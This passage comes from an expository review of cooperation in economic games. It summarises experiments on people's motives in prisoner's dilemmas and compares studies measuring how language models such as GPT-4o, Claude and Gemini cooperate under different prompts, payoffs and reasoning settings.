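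Reputation did not explain the repeated games well either. If selfish players were imitating cooperators, the cooperation rate should have fallen below 10% by the fifth round. It stayed above 50% through the ninth, and in the final round, when a reputation could no longer benefit a player, 14 of 60 choices were still cooperative. Only 3 of the 30 pairs played as the reputation theory predicts. Cooper and colleagues concluded that neither theory alone could explain their results, because reputation can't explain cooperation in the one-shot games and their model of altruism predicts too little cooperation in the repeated ones.

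### Evidence that cooperators care about others

In the Santa Barbara games, both players earned the same amount from mutual cooperation. Raising that amount increased total earnings, but also made an equal outcome more attractive and raised the lowest payoff. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated these motives by paying the two players different amounts for mutual cooperation. Their participants were 150 undergraduates at a private university in California.

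In one version of the $4 game, mutual cooperation paid one player $4 and the other $6. If the player who got $4 cares about total earnings, they should cooperate more often than in the equal version, because their partner receives $2 more at no extra cost. If they want to help whoever is worst off, they should cooperate equally often, because the lowest payoff is still $4. If they dislike inequality, they should cooperate less often. These players' cooperation rate fell from 37% in the equal version to 24%, as expected if they dislike inequality.

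Schneider and Shields also asked the students what they would do if they knew their partner had already cooperated or defected. The table shows the results for the 75 students who received the smaller amount in the unequal game and the 75 who received the larger one.

| Group | Mutual cooperation pays player / partner | Cooperation without knowing the partner's move | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
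|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller amount | $4 / $4 | 37% | 37% | 1% |
| Smaller amount | $4 / $6 | 24% | 35% | 5% |
| Larger amount | $4 / $4 | 35% | 40% | 8% |
| Larger amount | $6 / $4 | 36% | 57% | 7% |
| Larger amount | $6 / $6 | 51% | 57% | 7% |

When the students who would end up behind knew that their partner had cooperated, they cooperated 35% of the time, almost as often as in the equal game. The outcome was just as unequal as before, so this weakens the case for inequality aversion. These students may have cooperated less in the original game partly because they trusted their partner less when the payoffs were unequal, but their stated expectations of cooperation fell only slightly, from 51% to 48%. The effect of unequal payoffs on cooperation was also small and not statistically significant in a version with payoffs about five times as large.

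The last two columns are more informative about concern for others in general. After a defection, a player could give the partner $5 more by giving up $1, and at most 8% did so. Very few people are unconditional altruists at that price. After the partner cooperated in the $6 game, the player chose between $6 for each of them and $7 for themselves with $1 for the partner. Here 57% gave up the extra dollar. This choice is hard to misunderstand, and the players already knew the partner's move, so they can't have given up the dollar because they expected the partner to choose the same way. For these students, the utility of an outcome evidently depended on more than their own payoff. They may have cared about the partner's earnings, equality or returning a favour.

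Each choice was unlikely to affect a student's pay, though, because the computer selected only a few of each student's many decisions for payment. An answer about what to do as second mover had a 1 in 24 chance of being selected, and then counted only if the partner had actually made the move that the answer was for.

The students also made 15 choices about how to divide money with another person, which resemble a series of dictator games. Those who divided more generously cooperated more, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the same motive operates in both games, but generosity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in cooperation. Some of the correlation might come from wanting to look good, since people in dictator games may give because they feel the experimenter expects it.

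In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (Baader, Gächter and colleagues, 2022), Mechanical Turk workers and Nottingham students played eight games in which one player moves after seeing the other's choice. More than 70% of participants changed their strategy as second mover at least once. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would earn them less or cost the partner more. This pattern could reflect concern for others, but selfish players who sometimes make random mistakes could produce a similar one. Baader and colleagues therefore ran another experiment to measure the two separately.

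In that experiment, 97 students decided in 64 games whether to return a partner's cooperation. In some games, cooperating earned the second mover more, so even a selfish player would do better by not always defecting. Of the students, 12% always chose the larger payoff for themselves and 6% always cooperated. For most of the rest, Baader and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to the partner's payoff, how erratically they chose and whether they leaned towards cooperation whatever the payoffs. The weight on the partner's payoff was significantly positive for 66% of all 97 students, so mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why most of them cooperated. However, the second mover never earned less than the partner in any of the games, so the weight could reflect either altruism or a dislike of being ahead.

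### Cooperation that benefits nobody

If people cooperate to help their partner, they should stop when there is no partner to help. *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games* (Cox, Karam and Murphy, 2017) tested this with 93 students at Durham University. Two players who both cooperated earned £5 each, and two who both defected earned £1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned £7 and the cooperator earned nothing. In one group, 44 students played with each other. The other 49 played against choices that members of the first group had already made, and they knew that those people would receive nothing from the new game. Of the 44 students with real partners, 12 cooperated (27%), compared with 11 of the 49 without (22%). Cox and colleagues concluded that social preferences are not the main reason people cooperate in such games.

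The experiment was too small to support this conclusion. Students cooperated about 5 percentage points more with real partners, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 13 points less to 22 points more. Real partners may therefore have made no difference, or they may have accounted for most of the cooperation in the first group. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may lack statistical power, and estimate that they would need at least 1,000 students per group to detect a difference as small as the one they observed.

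Still, concern for a partner's earnings can't explain why 11 students cooperated when it could not help anyone. Some may have enjoyed doing what felt right or followed a habit from everyday life. A student could also have had a selfish reason to cooperate if they took their own choice as evidence of how similar students choose, because that evidence applies equally to a choice somebody made last week.

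Players may also have cooperated because they were confused. A player might misread the table, fail to notice that defecting earns more in both columns, or mistakenly think that cooperating will encourage the partner to cooperate. Several researchers, including Houser and Kurzban in 2002, have looked for such confusion in repeated public goods games by replacing the other group members with computers. The computers copy the contributions of earlier human players, and nobody receives the computers' earnings. A contribution to the common pot then costs the player money and helps no one, so researchers can attribute it to confusion. Baader and colleagues accept that there is considerable evidence that errors and confusion matter in public goods games.

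It is less clear that confusion explains cooperation in the simpler prisoner's dilemma. Gächter and colleagues made the participants in their main experiments answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly before each game, and many still cooperated. These questions would detect whether people had misread the payoff table, but not whether they had compared the two actions. If confusion were the main cause, we would also expect people who reason well to cooperate less. But Charness and colleagues found that, with payoffs and expectations held constant, each additional 100 points on the SAT, a US university admissions test, was associated with a cooperation rate 2.7 percentage points higher. Schneider and Shields found almost no correlation (0.06) between cooperation and scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers. Neither result rules out confusion in some players, but it is least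 likely in those who cooperated after learning that their partner had cooperated.

### Why altruism explains little in repeated games

In *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014) asked whether generous people cooperate more when they play the same partner repeatedly. They had 278 people in the Boston area play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another, and the computer reversed one move in eight at random. Afterwards, each participant divided $6 with a stranger in a dictator game, and 45% gave something.

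In the version of the repeated game where cooperating gave the partner only 3 units, selfish players could not sustain cooperation, because each could always earn more by defecting. In this version, people who gave something in the dictator game cooperated an estimated 16 percentage points more often than those who gave nothing. In the other versions, where selfish players could sustain cooperation by rewarding and punishing each other, the difference was about 4 points and not statistically significant. A large majority of participants said they cared more about long-term earnings than about helping the partner, doing the right thing or avoiding upsetting the partner. Dreber and colleagues concluded that people cooperate in repeated games mainly to earn more.

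This finding is little evidence against altruism in one-shot games. If cooperating earns people more in the long run, selfish and generous people will both do it, so a measure of generosity can't predict who cooperates. Generosity did predict cooperation when selfish reasons for cooperating were missing, as they are in a one-shot game. But the evidence for this is fairly weak, since the result was only marginally significant when Dreber and colleagues measured generosity by the amount people gave instead of whether they gave anything.

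The dictator game could also have missed some altruists, because each dollar given was worth only a dollar to the recipient, whereas cooperating gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times what it cost. But giving in the dictator game does seem to reflect how people behave outside it. Dreber and colleagues cite studies in which people who gave more were also more likely to donate to charity and to return money that had reached them in misaddressed envelopes.

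### From paid people to language models

People's choices in these games show that their utilities differ from the stated payoffs, but researchers have not established how much of their cooperation comes from concern for others. A language model's cooperation is even harder to interpret because the model plays for points instead of money. In the $3 version at Santa Barbara, a cooperator gave up $4 if the partner cooperated and $1 if the partner defected. Unless such players misunderstood the game or expected their partner to choose as they did, they must have had some other motive that was worth at least $1 to them. A model can't buy anything with points, so its choice is more like a person's answer to a hypothetical question, and its cooperation doesn't imply a motive of any particular strength.

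Like the 49 Durham students in the second group, a model usually has no real partner. But those students knew that nobody else would benefit and still earned money for themselves, whereas a prompt typically describes the partner as though it existed. A model that cooperates may be responding to the partner's interests as described, or treating the exchange as an exercise.

Researchers can pay people for accurately predicting what their partners will do, which gives them a reason to think carefully and answer honestly. Payment may not be essential, since Gächter and colleagues cite evidence that people's unpaid predictions are about as accurate. A model can also predict what its partner will do, but researchers can't assume that a reward would make it more careful or more honest. They can still compare its predictions with what partners do, as Charness and colleagues did with their players.

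The Iowa players cooperated less after ten games with other people, but a model given the same prompt in 20 separate conversations starts afresh each time. Its 20 answers are all first choices, so they may be weak evidence of how it would play after meeting a few defectors.

Researchers can use many of the same methods with language models. They can change one payoff at a time, reveal the partner's move, or remove the partner. They can also question a model about the payoffs before it plays, as Gächter and colleagues questioned their participants. This would show whether the model had misread the payoff table, but it would not detect a mistake in strategy, such as GPT-4o's attempts to stay unpredictable in *CoopEval*. As with people, researchers should not expect one cooperation rate to hold across different games.

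## Cooperation rates measured in language models

Researchers have measured cooperation rates from 0% to 100% in language models, sometimes in two models from the same developer. The tests also differ widely, especially in whether the prompt tells the model what goal to pursue.

### Prompts that set no aim

Li and Shirado gave the same one-shot games to eight models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic, with 100 trials per model and game. The prompts gave the models no goal. The table shows how often each model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, and how many of its 100 points it gave away on average in the dictator game.

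| Model | Reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Points given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 | Yes | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | Yes | 96 | 93 | 32 |

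Each developer's reasoning model cooperated less than its other model, but the size of the drop varied widely. The comparison for Claude is the cleanest because users can switch on extended thinking in the same model. Doing so lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only from 100 to 96. The other pairs are separate models, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap. Models can also defect without reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model and cooperated only 3 times.

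The dictator game results make it harder to call the reasoning models greedy, as the paper's title does. Each point given was worth only one point to the partner, so a player who wanted only to maximize its own points would have kept all 100. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, yet it gave away 28 points on average. o1 gave 42 points on average but nothing in 16% of its trials, so it must have averaged about 50, an even split, in the rest.

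DeepSeek-V3 also split its points almost evenly. An inequality-averse player who doubts its partner would behave the same way, sharing when it controls the outcome but refusing to risk ending up with less than a defector. The model may instead have learned that people often divide money in half. Li and Shirado did not ask the models what they expected their partners to do, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

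In another of their games, one player took points from another, and the model could punish the taker by giving up 6 of its own points to remove 30 of the taker's. R1 punished the taker in all 100 trials, GPT-4o in 98 and o1 in 59. Punishing earned nothing within the game, so R1 was not simply maximizing its points, even though it defected in every prisoner's dilemma.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason before answering. In the public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by more than half. These results are better evidence that reasoning matters, because the model stayed the same. However, in one trial with five steps, GPT-4o's last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", though it hadn't been asked to be self-interested. The model seems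 to have worked out what a player of such a game is supposed to want and pursued it. Asking a model to reconsider can also suggest that its first answer was wrong.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer public goods game, in which seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Agents then decided how much to contribute to their group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

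The four non-reasoning models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average and never free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and free-rode in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview free-rode in 51%. The results for o3-mini, a later reasoning model, fit this pattern less well. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, while it free-rode in 7%, 0% and 30% of decisions respectively. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run.

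Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of their prompts. But the prompts displayed each agent's cumulative payoff, and the prompt for choosing a group asked for "the best strategy to follow moving forward". A model could easily read this as an instruction to earn as much as possible. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens on average in this game, although it hardly ever cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma. This game was repeated and included rewards, so contributing could raise a model's own payoff.

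### Prompts that ask for points

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model from Alibaba, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted the models to get as many points as possible in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game, and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player invests with another, who may keep the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two players do best together by both naming a high number, but each gains by naming a number slightly lower than the other's.

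The five newer models defected almost every time in all four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemini 3 Flash did so even when it had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in every game except the public goods game, where it kept its endowment in about 80% of cases. In Li and Shirado's version of that game, it had contributed in 96% of cases.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that make cooperation pay, and left the aim as it was.

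- **Repetition.** The same players keep meeting, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players get a new partner in each round and see the partner's past moves. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator move for them. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the other player doesn't, delegating earns exactly what defecting would.
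- **Contracts.** Players may agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose a defector must pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns 1.

The models designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if every player signed it.

The table shows the results as a share of the possible collective gain, where 0% is what the players would earn if all defected and 100% is what they would earn if all cooperated. These figures are averages over the four games and six models, not cooperation rates. For the prisoner's dilemma, though, one can calculate the cooperation rate by subtracting 1 from the average score, because each cooperative move takes 1 point from the player who makes it and gives the other player 2.

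| Rules | Share of possible collective gain, four games | Cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma, from average scores |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 10% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | 36% |
| Reputation, partner's own history | 32% | 41% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% |
| Mediation | 70% | 83% |
| Contracts | 80% | 84% |

Models with the same selfish aim cooperated in about a tenth of their moves under one set of rules and in more than four fifths under another, so the increase did not require them to care more about their partners. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the models' written reasons. Under the second set of rules, the most common reasons for cooperating were maximizing one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy (a best response to what the others are likely to do).

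In a further simulation, users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most. The collective gain fell to 2% without any mechanism, but rose to at least 99% with repetition, mediation or contracts. Selecting models for their own earnings therefore lowered or raised cooperation depending on the rules.

GPT-4o did badly in both settings. It often cooperated when this lowered its score, and it often failed to delegate to a mediator when delegating would have raised it. With mediators, its average score was 24% of the way from universal defection to universal cooperation, compared with 76% to 87% for GPT-5.2, Claude and the two versions of Gemini. A generous player would have had no reason to turn down a mediator that helped everyone, which strengthens the suspicion that GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in the one-shot game because it was confused about strategy.

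Some models cooperate even when told to maximize their points. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open-weight models each play 100 rounds with a fixed partner. The prompt told them to choose "ONLY to maximize your total points", but also that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Cooperation rates ranged from 28% for Microsoft's Phi to 100% for Qwen. The study ran only one series of rounds per model and condition. The prompt also listed the cooperative action first, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100% too.

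### Why the rates can't be compared directly

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, some of the more recent models to play the game. The models played 20 rounds against scripted partners that they took to be people. Half of the partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often forgiving defection. The other half were extortionate, cooperating just often enough to keep the model cooperating while they exploited it. The prompt described the partner's reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face. As in an earlier experiment with people, the instructions described points as tickets for a $30 lottery, but the models had no prize to win.

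The table sets these measurements side by side.

| Study | Models | Aim in the prompt | Game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Eight models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | 0% to 100% cooperation; GPT-4o 95% |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, o1-mini, o3-mini and others | None, but the prompt displayed cumulative payoffs | Public goods game over 15 rounds, with optional rewards and punishments | 27% to 94% of tokens contributed; GPT-4o 69% |
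| Tewolde and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o | Maximize own total points | One-shot prisoner's dilemma | Close to 0% cooperation; GPT-4o about half |
| Gao and Raffo | Five small open models | Maximize own total points, while deciding as a human | Prisoner's dilemma over 100 rounds, fixed partner | 28% to 100% cooperation |
| de Melo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2; older models including GPT-4o | Points described as lottery tickets | Prisoner's dilemma over 20 rounds, scripted partners | 52% to 57% cooperation for the three newer models; GPT-4o 43% |

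GPT-4o appears in four of the five studies, and its measured cooperation rate ranges from 43% to 95%. De Melo and colleagues' figure is low partly because half of GPT-4o's partners were exploiting it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues measured tokens contributed, so an agent that always contributes half its endowment counts as 50% cooperative without ever making an all-or-nothing choice. The studies also used different versions of GPT-4o, with Tewolde and colleagues testing the May 2024 version and de Melo and colleagues the August 2024 version.

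Only Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-4o reason step by step before playing the prisoner's dilemma. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, such reasoning alone cut GPT-4o's cooperation by about two thirds. It could therefore explain much of the gap between the two studies, even if the stated aim had no effect.

Comparing old and new models across these studies is especially risky. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 trials without reasoning, while Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this is because developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. That may be right, but the older model was given no aim, while the newer one was instructed to maximize its points. That difference alone would change the choice of a model that follows instructions.

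### Weaker social preferences or better play?

The fall in cooperation has two main interpretations. Training may have weakened newer models' default disposition to help their partners, or newer models may have become better at pursuing the goal that the prompt sets or seems to imply. These possibilities have different consequences outside the game. A model with weaker social preferences might neglect other people's interests whenever its instructions leave room for this, while one that is merely better at following instructions might protect those interests if asked to.

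*CoopEval*'s one-shot results can't decide between them, because a considerate model that accepts the assigned goal will defect just as a selfish one will.

Li and Shirado's results are better evidence for weaker social preferences, because their prompts set no goal and reasoning models still cooperated less. Reasoning models also gave less in the dictator game, which has no partner's move to predict and hardly any strategy to get wrong. But GPT-4o's step about ensuring self-interest suggests that models may assume a goal when the prompt sets none. A model trained on a great deal of game theory may treat a prompt about points and partners as a problem with a correct answer. R1 was also willing to give up points to punish others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had lost all concern for how others fare or behave.

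Some of the high rates in older models may not have reflected concern for others. De Melo and colleagues included a control called the harmony game, in which cooperating earned a player 8 points if the partner cooperated and 7 if the partner defected, while defecting earned 7 or 3 in the same two cases. Cooperating is better for a selfish player and also helps the partner, so there is no dilemma. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time on average. They often copied the partner's last move or reacted to its reputation, neither of which should have mattered. All three had earned a perfect score on a quiz about the rules.

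Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of the harmony game. These newer models respond to the payoffs much more reliably than the older ones did. This supports the second interpretation, since a player who often misses the better action in an easy game will probably also miss it in a prisoner's dilemma, where the mistake looks like generosity. Social preferences may have changed as well.

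The written reasons that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues quote show the same difficulty. o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Llama 3.3 70B, the most generous model in the study, wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Both gave their own earnings as a reason. But if all seven agents are in one group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so Llama's claim is false unless its contribution also brings rewards or encourages others to contribute, a possibility Llama did mention. Its generosity may still have come from an optimistic estimate of its own payoff, which a better reasoner might not have made.

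Across all their agents, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did find that those in groups that cooperated more over time talked more about fostering cooperation. This is some evidence of a different attitude, although a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe what produced its choice. A more direct test, covered in the next section, is to change only the aim and keep the model and game the same.

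### Comparisons with people

Early studies mostly found that language models cooperated at least as much as people. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello had three models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against opponents that defected at different rates. All three cooperated at least as much as a typical person, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Tewolde and colleagues describe these models as unusually forgiving. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old.

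More recently, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) claimed a closer match to human behavior in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They compared three small open models with more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, using 121 one-shot games. Players always got 10 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while the payoff for cooperating alone ranged from 0 to 10 and for defecting alone from 5 to 15. Some of these games are prisoner's dilemmas. In others, a selfish player does best by cooperating, or by matching the partner's choice.

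Over all the games, people cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Llama and Qwen were about equally close to people on average, but only Llama's rates rose and fell across the games in roughly the way people's did. Qwen mostly chose what game theory predicts for players who want as many points as possible. Because a model can have a similar average to people and still respond very differently to the payoffs, a claim that it matches them should rest on a comparison across many games, like the one Cera Palatsi and colleagues made.

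Their match also depended on how they obtained the answers. When they asked Llama only for the label of its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern became clear only after they guided the model through logical steps and used Qwen to filter out responses that failed a logic check. The whole procedure reproduces the human pattern, but it is less clear that Llama by itself has a human-like disposition, since it behaved quite differently without the procedure.

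Matching a group's average is also weak evidence that a model behaves like the individuals in it. The original researchers sorted the festival visitors into types. About 17% always cooperated, 30% cooperated only when doing so couldn't leave them with less than their partner, and 20% pursued the largest possible payoff. Others avoided the worst outcome or followed no clear rule. The 48% average combines all of these people. A single model that chooses at random with the right probability in each game could produce the same averages without resembling any of the main types.

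People and models can also reach similar cooperation rates by different means. In the game with optional rewards and punishments, Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, and people in the original experiment contributed 18.3. But people used 1.66 punishments for each reward, while Llama used 0.06. A group of Llama agents might therefore fare much worse than a group of people against a determined free-rider.

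How players respond to a change in the rules can be more informative than their cooperation rate. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing. That drop makes sense if people cooperate partly so that the same partner will cooperate with them later. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. Phi's rate moved in the opposite direction from people's, rising from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing partners.

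### Two models with the same rate

An average cooperation rate reveals little about motives, as the newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested show. Over the whole experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 57% of rounds and GPT-5.2 in 54%, a statistically insignificant difference. Both cooperated with generous partners and mostly defected against extortionate ones. An evaluator who saw only these figures would conclude that the two models have much the same attitude to their partners.

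In the last round, a player can no longer gain anything by keeping its partner's goodwill. Each model played this round with a generous partner in 90 games. Claude cooperated in all 90 and GPT-5.2 in none. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 55 (61%), and people in the earlier experiment cooperated in 52% of such games. GPT-5.2 defected even in conditions where it had predicted that its partner would probably cooperate. Throughout the games, it had behaved like a player who wants points and cooperates only as long as doing so earns more of them.

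Claude's choice needs a different explanation, but unconditional altruism doesn't fit. Mutual cooperation paid 5 points each, mutual defection paid 3 each, and a lone defector earned 7 and left the other player with 2. When Claude cooperated with a partner it expected to cooperate, it gave up 2 points and its partner got 3 more. An altruist would do this if it valued its partner's points at least two thirds as much as its own. The same altruist would also cooperate with a partner it expected to defect, because that would cost it 1 point and give the partner 4. But Claude, like the other models, generally defected in the last round against extortionate partners.

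A player who dislikes unequal outcomes or wants to return a kindness would behave as Claude did. So would a model that settled on tit-for-tat in the first few rounds and kept copying its partner's previous move without considering whether the last round was different. Claude's written explanations mention both tit-for-tat and a "genuine willingness to cooperate", but de Melo and colleagues warn that such explanations may be rationalizations. Claude's cooperation in the last round does show that it wasn't playing to maximize its own points, whereas GPT-5.2's cooperation in the previous rounds could have been an attempt to do so.

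## Experiments that change the instructions, payoffs or wording

If a model's choices express a stable preference over outcomes, they should depend on the outcomes and not on how the prompt describes them. Renaming the actions or translating the game into another language doesn't change the outcomes, so the choices should stay the same. Lowering the payoff for cooperating relative to defecting does change the outcomes, and should make cooperation less common. Researchers can test these predictions by changing one feature of a prompt at a time, which avoids comparing studies that differ in many ways.

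The expected effect of multiplying every payoff by 10 is less obvious. Defecting still earns more, whatever the partner does. The altruist, the inequality-averse player and the selfish player who expects its partner to make the same choice all choose as they did before, because the quantities each one compares all grow tenfold. An altruist who gave up 1 point so that its partner gained 2 now gives up 10 so that its partner gains 20, which is the same ratio.

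Multiplying the payoffs does matter to a player who also values something that isn't multiplied. Suppose a player gets a satisfaction worth 1.5 points from doing the right thing. This player will give up 1 point to cooperate, but not 10. People often face this trade-off with money, because money has uses outside the game. Someone may give up 100 yen to feel decent but refuse to give up 10,000. Points have no outside use unless the prompt gives them one, so a game for 20 points isn't bigger in any clear sense than a game for 2. If a model's choices change when the points are multiplied, it may be treating points like money or reacting to how the numbers look.

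### Five models with neutral labels

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the usual wording of the prisoner's dilemma and called cooperation L and defection R. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the other got 0. The prompt described an interaction over "several rounds", with the total number of points as the final reward. The models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation.

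Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and 50 times what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. They also tried a one-shot version and versions of the repeated game with one added sentence. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
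|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| After only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| After both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |
| One-shot game | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| First round, with "Maximize your own number of points" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
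| First round, with "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 |
| First round, with "Be a saint" | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Pal and colleagues chose settings that make most of these models give nearly the same answer every time. Fifty identical answers are therefore closer to one observation than to 50 independent ones, and a slightly different prompt might have produced the other answer all 50 times.

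Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round of the repeated game, but three of them (Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5) never cooperated in the one-shot game. These three evidently cooperated because more rounds would follow. Pal and colleagues also told the models the probability that the game would end after each round, which ranged from 1% to 50%. At every probability, the three models cooperated in the first round at least 49 times out of 50.

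A selfish player could have made the same first-round choices. Suppose the partner responds to a defection by defecting in every later round, and the game has a 50% chance of ending after each round. Cooperating throughout then earns 6 points on average, and so does defecting throughout (5 in the first round and an average of 1 from later rounds). If the chance of ending is lower, cooperating earns more.

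The one-shot result is also striking for GPT-4o because it cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot games. Neither study's prompt asked it to reason in writing or told it to maximize its points. But Li and Shirado described the cooperative action as giving points to a partner, while Pal and colleagues called it L. The payoffs also differed. An altruist that expected its partner to cooperate would cooperate in Li and Shirado's game if it valued the partner's points at least half as much as its own, but in Pal and colleagues' game only if it valued them at least two thirds as much. A preference that happened to fall between these values could explain both results, but the change of description seems a more likely cause.

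Llama cooperated in all 50 one-shot games. It may have had some regard for the other player, but the cooperative action, L, was also named first in every prompt, and Pal and colleagues did not swap the labels. Llama did not choose L in every situation, so a fixed bias toward the letter can't explain all its answers, though it could explain some.

### What an added instruction changes

When the instructions included the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o switched to defecting almost always. Claude defected in every situation. Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, and then in 12 and 15 out of 50 cases respectively.

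This was not obviously a good way to maximize points. Against a partner that plays as GPT-4o did without the instruction, constant defection earns 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, while cooperation earns 3 points in every round. In *CoopEval*, models with the same aim cooperated in about three quarters of their moves when the prisoner's dilemma was repeated, but those models could reason before answering. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o may have taken the added sentence as a cue to give the textbook answer to a one-shot dilemma.

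GPT-5, which Pal and colleagues ran at its high reasoning setting, still cooperated in all 50 first rounds when told to maximize its points. Together with its defection in the one-shot game, this suggests that GPT-5 was already playing for points when the prompt set no explicit aim, and that it cooperated in the long game because doing so earns more points. Llama also still cooperated in the first round under the same instruction, but this cannot explain its behavior, because it cooperated in the one-shot game too.

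Instructions to be kind also changed the models' behavior, though not always in the expected direction. When told to be a saint, four models cooperated in every situation, even after the partner had exploited them. Llama, given the same instruction, retaliated in all 50 cases where the partner had exploited it, although without the instruction it had cooperated in 13 of them.

### Raising the price of cooperation

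In another version of the repeated game, Pal and colleagues varied x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating, from 0 to 10. Cooperating gave the partner 10 more points, and neither amount depended on what the partner did. Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and x points if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the defector got 10 + x.

In a one-shot game, these payoffs would measure altruism directly. An altruist who values each of its partner's points *a* times as much as one of its own cooperates when *a* is at least x/10, so the value of x at which it stops cooperating reveals *a*. In a repeated game, however, a selfish player whose partner never cooperates again after a defection should cooperate when the probability of another round is at least x/10. Because the two conditions have the same form, a model that cooperates less as x rises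 is responding sensibly to the payoffs, but it may be weighing either its partner's points or its own future points.

The table shows how often out of 50 the models cooperated at four of the eleven costs.

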